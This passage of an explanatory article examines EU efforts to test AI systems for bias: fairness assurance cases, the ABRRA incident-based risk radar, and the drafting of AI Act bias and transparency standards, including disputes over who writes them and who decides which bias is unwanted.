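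The choice of measure is still difficult, because definitions of fairness conflict. Boufaied et al. (2025) list several, including demographic parity, which requires similar outcomes across groups, and equalised odds, the standard FRA used. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants hold a licence needed for the job. Software that invites exactly the licence holders makes no errors, so it satisfies equalised odds, but it invites twice as many men as women. To satisfy demographic parity with the same 90 invitations, it would have to invite 45 men and 45 women, turning away 15 men with a licence and inviting 15 women without one.

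An assurance case cannot resolve this conflict, but it requires the company to state its choice. Wazir told MOSTLY AI that outsiders could then check whether a company had followed its own definition. They would still have to judge whether the definition was good, and a company might pick one its system already meets. Including the people affected and a challenger makes it harder to do that, unless the company can overrule them.

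The approach has support from outside the project. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, argue that discrimination often happens because nobody specified precise fairness requirements or verified them. Their position paper does not, however, show that such procedures make systems fairer.

The project's own results don't show it either. Reisinger and Wazir give no measurements of bias before and after the teams used the method. They do report lessons, for example that some companies struggled to build the knowledge of data quality that fairness tests require, and they note that they could not work with larger, more established organisations.

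leiwand.ai describes work for two of the partners on *AI Tech & Solutions*, again without test results. It tested an open-source version of Intact's algorithm, which looks for anomalies in audits, on data representative of food safety audits. At rotable it inspected the code and data, and found that the matching relied on a fixed mathematical formula. A formula like that can't pick up prejudice from training data, but the people who write it can still build in an unfair priority. The project did produce a handbook on assurance cases, which other teams can try, and a process model that leiwand.ai's website still calls a draft.

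### A risk radar built on known incidents

leiwand.ai's Algorithmic Bias Risk Radar (ABRRA) is meant to use past cases to show development teams early on which biases to test for. On its page *ABRRA*, the company promised an AI-based tool, "the first of its kind", with a database of thousands of AI incidents, and said it expected the tool in 2026. These incidents are recorded cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The tool would compare a planned system with similar ones in the database. A company planning recruitment software, for instance, might learn that earlier systems had steered women towards part-time nursing or cleaning jobs, and could test for that before launch.

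leiwand.ai developed ABRRA with TU Wien from June 2024 to 30 November 2025. The plan was for a prototype that would use language models and statistical methods to find patterns in the incidents. The final summary in FFG's *ABRRA* record, as it stood in May 2026, reports a database of AI bias incidents as the basis for an early-warning tool. It does not report a finished tool. The summary says the database meets the highest standards for data quality and agreement between labellers, but gives neither the number of incidents nor a measure of agreement. By August, FFG had the project listed as still running, with the same end date and no final summary, so its status is unclear.

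Thousands of bias incidents would be a large number compared with those in *AI for All* (2024), which examined 551 incidents from one public database and 310 from another and found that 189 and 144, respectively, concerned diversity and inclusion. ABRRA is also not the only resource on AI incidents. In April 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative released a free web tool, presented in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026), that shows risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. A carefully labelled database devoted to bias could still be more useful to someone assessing a particular system.

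The greater difficulty is that incident records contain only the harm that somebody noticed and reported. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that the main databases collect public reports. A rejected applicant seldom learns that software ranked her 45th, let alone why, so she has nothing to report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) adds that the people who submit and review incidents may bring in their own biases, such as those related to their politics or country. Agreement between labellers doesn't help with missing cases, because they can only label the reports they have.

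Suppose 100 recruitment systems and 100 systems for allocating social housing are equally biased, but journalists expose 30 of the first and three of the second. A tool that counted incidents would rate recruitment as ten times riskier. If housing offices then tested less because their risk looked low, they would find even fewer problems, and the next version of the database would seem to confirm the rating. This is the feedback loop from the policing simulation, with incident reports in place of police records. A match in ABRRA would be a good reason to test for a particular bias, but finding no match would not justify skipping the test.

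## Writing bias and transparency standards for the AI Act

A team that knows which bias to look for still has to decide how to test for it and how much testing is enough. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but does not say how accurate recruitment software must be or how a company should measure it. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The EU has regulated product safety this way since 1985.

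### From request to presumption of conformity

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025, after the Act had become law. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for the standards, including risk management, dataset quality, transparency and accuracy. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021, and experts join it through their national body. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not write the standards.

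A draft European standard carries the prefix prEN. When it is ready, it goes to public enquiry, where national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. To pass, it needs votes in favour from enough national members, and those members must represent enough of the population. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, met neither condition in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The standard was published by July, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité.

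Normally the national bodies then hold a formal vote on the final text. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. This citation gives the standard its main legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the Act's requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. But the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* notes that this applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a standard left out feedback loops, a company that followed it would get no presumption of conformity on them.

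The standards are late. The Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026 (French banking supervisor ACPR, 2026). The July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Wazir's three projects

Wazir's most advanced project is ISO/IEC 12792, an international standard on transparency published in 2025. *EU AI Act and Standards*, a set of workshop slides (Wazir, 2024), lists Wazir as its project editor, a role that includes proposing responses to comments on drafts.

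The standard classifies the information that people might need about an AI system and relates each item to their different purposes, according to the scope in NISO's *New and Emerging Specs & Standards (December 2025)* (2025). Wazir similarly thinks that an auditor and a consumer need different information. A company can use such a classification to identify what it might disclose, but the classification does not set disclosure requirements. JTC 21 is writing a separate transparency standard for the AI Act, prEN 18229-2.

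Wazir says in a profile for StandICT.eu that ISO/IEC 12792 supports the transparency part of the Commission's request. It may well be useful there, but international standards do not automatically suit the Act. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for the Act's quality management rules, partly because that standard treats risk differently.

Wazir is also project editor, with Lauriane Aufrant, of ISO/IEC 23282, which covers how to choose a method for evaluating a language system, carry out the evaluation and interpret the result. The choice of method can greatly affect how good a system appears. In Amnesty's 2019 data, about 1 per cent of the items were hate speech, so a program that flagged nothing would be right about 99 per cent of the time but have a false negative rate of 100 per cent. The standard also sets requirements for the technical resources used in a test, because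 these can affect the result. In the FRA experiments, the same English detectors did much better on Twitter posts than on invented sentences. In February 2026 ETUC reported that the draft had won approval with comments, and in July Portail Qualité still listed it as under development.

The third project, prEN 18283, deals most directly with bias. Wazir contributes to it and had a short fellowship from StandICT.eu for the work. The draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices in the algorithm. That breadth is sensible, because FRA's policing simulation produced distorted predictions even from accurate historical records.

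Work on prEN 18283 began in November 2024. Experts spent three days on it in Delft in January 2026 and hoped to send it to the Commission by mid-June. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) now lists a draft dated November 2026. This suggests the public enquiry has opened, since DIN (2025) dated its draft of the quality management standard December 2025, in the middle of that standard's enquiry. DIN gives no dates for the prEN 18283 enquiry, but if the 12 weeks began in November, they will end in early 2027.

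### What small firms need

Wazir's main argument for these standards is that small and medium-sized firms "often lack the resources to identify appropriate methods for compliance through extensive research", as Wazir told StandICT.eu. A firm that can't pay specialists to compare definitions of fairness may choose an unsuitable test or skip testing.

In the 2024 workshop, Wazir said that because the law is general, such a firm has to work out whether it applies to its product and what exactly it must do. Wazir also thought the law was based on too simple a view of how companies build AI. For example, a small firm might adapt another company's language model and sell the result to an employer that adds its own data. Each of the three can introduce bias, and each may assume that another has tested for it. Wazir argued that requirements should be "Clear", "Simple" and "Effective", and that standards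 could help with testing and with dividing responsibilities.

These aims can conflict. "The gap in rejection rates must be below three percentage points" is clear and simple, but for some systems a gap in rejection rates is the wrong measure. Wazir holds that the right test depends on the use, and a standard that covered every use properly would be long. The number of standards is also a burden. A provider of recruitment software may need separate ones for risk, quality management, data, bias and several other subjects. DIN charges at least €143.40 for the quality management draft alone, and the staff time to read and apply all the standards would cost a small firm far more.

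Wazir also argues that shared methods protect the public, because consumers can rely on the products and auditors have more systematic work to inspect. This protection depends on someone inspecting the work, and Wazir has said that companies mostly assess themselves under the Act. A standard improves self-assessment, since a company that has skipped a prescribed test can't easily claim to have done its best, but a company can still run the test carelessly.

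Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of certain biometric systems may assess them itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must bring in an independent body.

In the interview with MOSTLY AI, Wazir also expected some pressure from reporting duties on social impact, liability rules and civil society groups that expose failures. The pressure from liability rules has since weakened, as the Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

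### Who decides which bias is unwanted

The scope of the draft standard prEN 18283 includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The provider is the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Read literally, the phrase lets them decide which biases count as unwanted, which could limit how much the standard protects people.

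It makes sense to speak of "unwanted bias" because some systems are meant to produce systematically different results for different groups. A program that estimates the risk of breast cancer, for example, should give women higher scores than men. No standard can list all such cases in advance, so someone has to specify what the system is meant to do. The phrase was already in the title of a 2024 international specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791.

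A problem arises when the specification is itself unfair. Suppose an employer wants software to invite only people who can work full time. Of 100 women and 100 men who are otherwise suitable, 60 women and 90 men can do so, and the software invites exactly those people. It has done what the employer specified, so the employer could say that the gap is not unwanted. ETUC's summary of the draft instead uses the phrase "not intended", which could give a different answer, because the employer may not have intended to invite fewer women even if it doesn't mind doing so. The word "and" also matters, because a software company may object to a bias that its customer is happy with.

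Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems, whether they want to or not, to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and to take appropriate measures against those biases. If the standard omitted part of this requirement, following it would not give providers a presumption of conformity for that part.

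The literal reading may also be too pessimistic. According to the scope, the standard "includes" unwanted bias and places it in the context of the AI Act, so the detailed requirements could still cover everything in Article 10. The Commission can insist on that. In reply to an inquiry by the EU's Ombudsman, it said it will review the standards against a checklist, which demands that requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests be reproducible. If the Commission applies the checklist strictly, a standard that let a company make a bias disappear by rewriting its specification would fail the review.

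Non-discrimination law applies whatever the standard contains. In a student paper, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act is a product-safety law that regulates bias as a technical matter and leaves discrimination to the EU's existing rules. Those rules also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral requirement puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification, even if nobody intended it. If an employer required full-time work, a court would ask whether the job really requires it, and the employer couldn't answer by pointing to a bias standard.

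But someone first has to bring the case and present facts that suggest discrimination. A rejected applicant knows about her own rejection but not about the 60 and the 90. The standard could help if it required companies to record such figures and to list every difference they regard as wanted, whom it affects and why. Companies would still decide which differences are wanted, but an auditor or a court could examine those decisions.

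The fAIr by design project likewise asked developers to state their own definition of fairness. Wazir described that approach in 2023, before work on prEN 18283 began, so she was not defending the draft's wording.

### Who sits on the committee

It matters who writes the standards because so much depends on a few words. Wazir has worked with Women in AI Austria and has taken part in standards meetings as an expert, an editor and a head of delegation. In the StandICT.eu profile, Wazir, who learned from more experienced colleagues, offers to help newcomers: "I feel it is my turn to give back".

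StandICT.eu has distributed over €7 million to more than 900 experts, or roughly €7,800 each on average. That helps someone from a small company, but it would not fund years of regular meetings. According to a trade union presentation at a January 2026 event held by CEN-CENELEC (2026), only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. The 34 national bodies cast the votes, and the unions do not have enough experts to send one to each. The unions have a formal right to give an opinion, described in the presentation as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth".

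The trade union confederation ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness within JTC 21, and its AI task force commented on two drafts in June 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group on risk and quality management. The EU helps fund both organisations. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part.

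In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting and that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations, along with minutes and working documents. It also wanted consultants to name their clients.

The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It based this on a survey that 146 of 195 eligible people answered. If 74 of the respondents belonged to these groups and all non-respondents worked for industry, the true share would be 38 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but ETUC also warns that the sample may not be representative. The label "independent" is also a problem, because a self-employed consultant may have industry clients.

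Outsiders cannot easily check the experts' affiliations. The Commission said it holds no record of them, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. A code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Wazir wants developers to disclose who collected their data and who paid for it. People who have to rely on a standard could reasonably ask who wrote it and who paid for that work.

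The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter from April, shows that the law was less settled than that. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public interest requires access to approved harmonised standards, but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

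On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested ways to do so. The decision does not establish that the mix of experts is balanced.

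### The decision to speed up

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took steps to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed publication without a formal vote after a positive enquiry, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains.

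The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reported that several committee members had warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The fast-tracked drafts included those on datasets and bias, where agreement was especially hard to reach. A group made up of people who are already active also favours those who had the means to become active.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defended the measures as exceptional and temporary. The working groups would still see and comment on each draft, and the public enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. That answers part of the criticism, but if the enquiry is positive and the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with the comments only in the next version of the standard. The quality management draft received well over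 a thousand comments. If the bias draft received as many and still passed, companies could be following a standard with known faults that had not yet been corrected.

In 2023, long before this decision, Wazir told MOSTLY AI that standards were "obviously lagging behind" a technology with far more funding, and hoped that experts would keep improving them.

If its enquiry runs into 2027, the bias standard has in any case missed its target. Postponing the Act's requirements to December 2027 also weakens the case for skipping the formal vote. Delay leaves the Commission less time for its review and small firms less time to apply the result, but JTC 21 should still answer the comments on prEN 18283 before publication, above all any about who decides which bias is unwanted.
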